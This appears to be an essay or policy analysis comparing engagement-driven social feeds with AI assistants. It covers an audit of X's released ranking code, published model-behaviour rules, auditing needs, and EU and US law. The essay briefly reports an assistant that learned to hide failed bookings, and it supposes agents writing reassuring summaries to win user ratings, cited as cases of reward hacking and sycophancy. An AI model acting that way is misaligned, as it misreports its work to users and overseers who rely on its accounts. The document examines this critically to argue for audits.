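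An agent that works for hours at a time gets few reactions from its user, which weakens engagement optimization but also makes those reactions less reliable. Suppose an agent spends three hours and 200 steps comparing flour suppliers for a bakery, and the user gives its summary a thumbs-up. She has rated only the summary. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to write reassuring summaries, much as the assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to hide failed bookings. In many cases, the developer could prevent this by checking the work itself, such as the suppliers' quoted prices and delivery dates.

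### Published rules for model behavior

Feed companies have long published rules on what people may post, but they rarely set a public standard for how ranking should treat the viewer. Developers of assistants have published standards for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and it accepts forms of reliance that people would endorse on reflection.

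Such rules give employees and outsiders something specific to hold a company to. They also give developers a target that doesn't depend on user reactions, since another model can grade replies against a written principle. But OpenAI published its rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the failed GPT-4o update, and its release process didn't require anyone to show that the model followed the rule.

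### What an audit would need

Bekavac and Mayer started from X's finished timeline and traced each decision backward through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. Some parts were fully visible, such as the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours. For others, the code showed a formula but not the values X uses, or showed only that it calls an outside service. In the worst cases, the code contained only a name, such as that of a table of "evergreen" content.

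The most important decisions were among the hardest to inspect. The release left out the outside models that score every post. The public code set all 30 ranking weights to zero, as placeholders for the real values. X has since narrowed this second gap by publishing weights for its rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine.

Reading the released code isn't enough to tell how X uses political labels. Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also log how many posts of each kind it served to a particular viewer. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has turned it on or which other systems read the logs.

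An equivalent audit of an assistant would need different material. The middle column below is based on the researchers' requests to X, and the last column extends those requests to assistants.

| Question | Needed for X's feed | Needed for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which behavior does the system reward? | Ranking weights in use | Reward models, the source of their labels and their shares in training |
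| Which parts are running? | Switches and a list of active pipelines | Model version, system prompt, router, memory selector and any best-of-N selector |
| How do models judge content? | Grok's prompts, label definitions and error rates | Instructions and error rates for the models that grade replies |
| Why did this version win? | History of experiments | Measures that decided each A/B test, and the versions that lost |
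| What did users receive? | Stored labels and logs | A sample of stored conversations, with personal details removed |

Working backward from an assistant's reply would soon fail, even if the company released everything it runs, because the reply depends on billions of parameters and none of them is labeled as the weight on hearts. An auditor would also need the training records. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that language models work in far more intricate ways than feeds.

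An assistant is easier than a feed to test from outside in one respect, because researchers can send it the same question a thousand times and change one fact about the user. To do this on X, they would need many accounts with matching histories, and the available posts would change while they worked. Testing an assistant this way can reveal flattery but not whether thumbs-up ratings, paid raters or something else produced it.

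Auditors also can't rely on companies' own labels. Bekavac and Mayer cite leaked files from Meta's AI agent Muse, which receives a message that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Services Act has specific rules for feeds. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling, assess and reduce the risks their design creates, and give vetted researchers access to non-public data. The law doesn't mention source code, and X released its code voluntarily. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising repository and researchers'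 access to data, but not over ranking.

These duties fit assistants poorly, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. A private chat doesn't do that, although an assistant's web search may fall under the DSA's rules for search engines. The EU's AI Act applies more directly. It bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and it requires providers to make clear that a person is dealing with an AI. Developers of general-purpose models must also document what a model is designed to optimize for. The AI Office can request this documentation, which could reveal a reward based on user reactions, but the public has no right to see it.

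In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what users post. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether that protection covers algorithmic recommendations. An assistant's developer has a weaker claim to it because the developer's own model generated the text. During oral argument in the case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generating content with AI goes beyond selecting what others have written and so wouldn't be protected. The risk of lawsuits therefore gives assistant developers a reason for caution that feed companies mostly lacked.

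California has laws on both kinds of product. A 2024 law, which the industry has challenged in court, restricts personalized "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent. A 2025 law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. An early draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law requires companies to disclose which user reactions they train on.

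### How the two are converging

Some of these differences are shrinking. X's feed uses Grok to label posts and a ranker adapted from a language model, and Meta is working on merging language models with its recommender systems. This gives feeds some of the problems of assistants. In 2023, researchers could see the architecture of the classifiers behind X's moderation decisions. Bekavac and Mayer found that some of those decisions now depend on Grok's judgments, and that nothing in the release defines "spam" or "slop". Publishing Grok's prompts and weights wouldn't fully solve this. Auditors would also need the stored labels, because the model might label the same post differently on a second run.

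A ranker that can process language could also let people tell a feed what they want, which is now one of the main advantages of assistants. Meanwhile, assistants now have advertisements, plugins and products to choose from, and businesses try to get theirs chosen.

Feeds and assistants are also starting to share data. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI in most countries to personalize the posts and ads they see in its other apps. Someone who discusses plans for a bakery with the assistant may then see videos about ovens. If Meta also let that person's reactions to the videos influence the assistant's replies, the feed's engagement data would reach the assistant even if nobody liked a reply in the chat.
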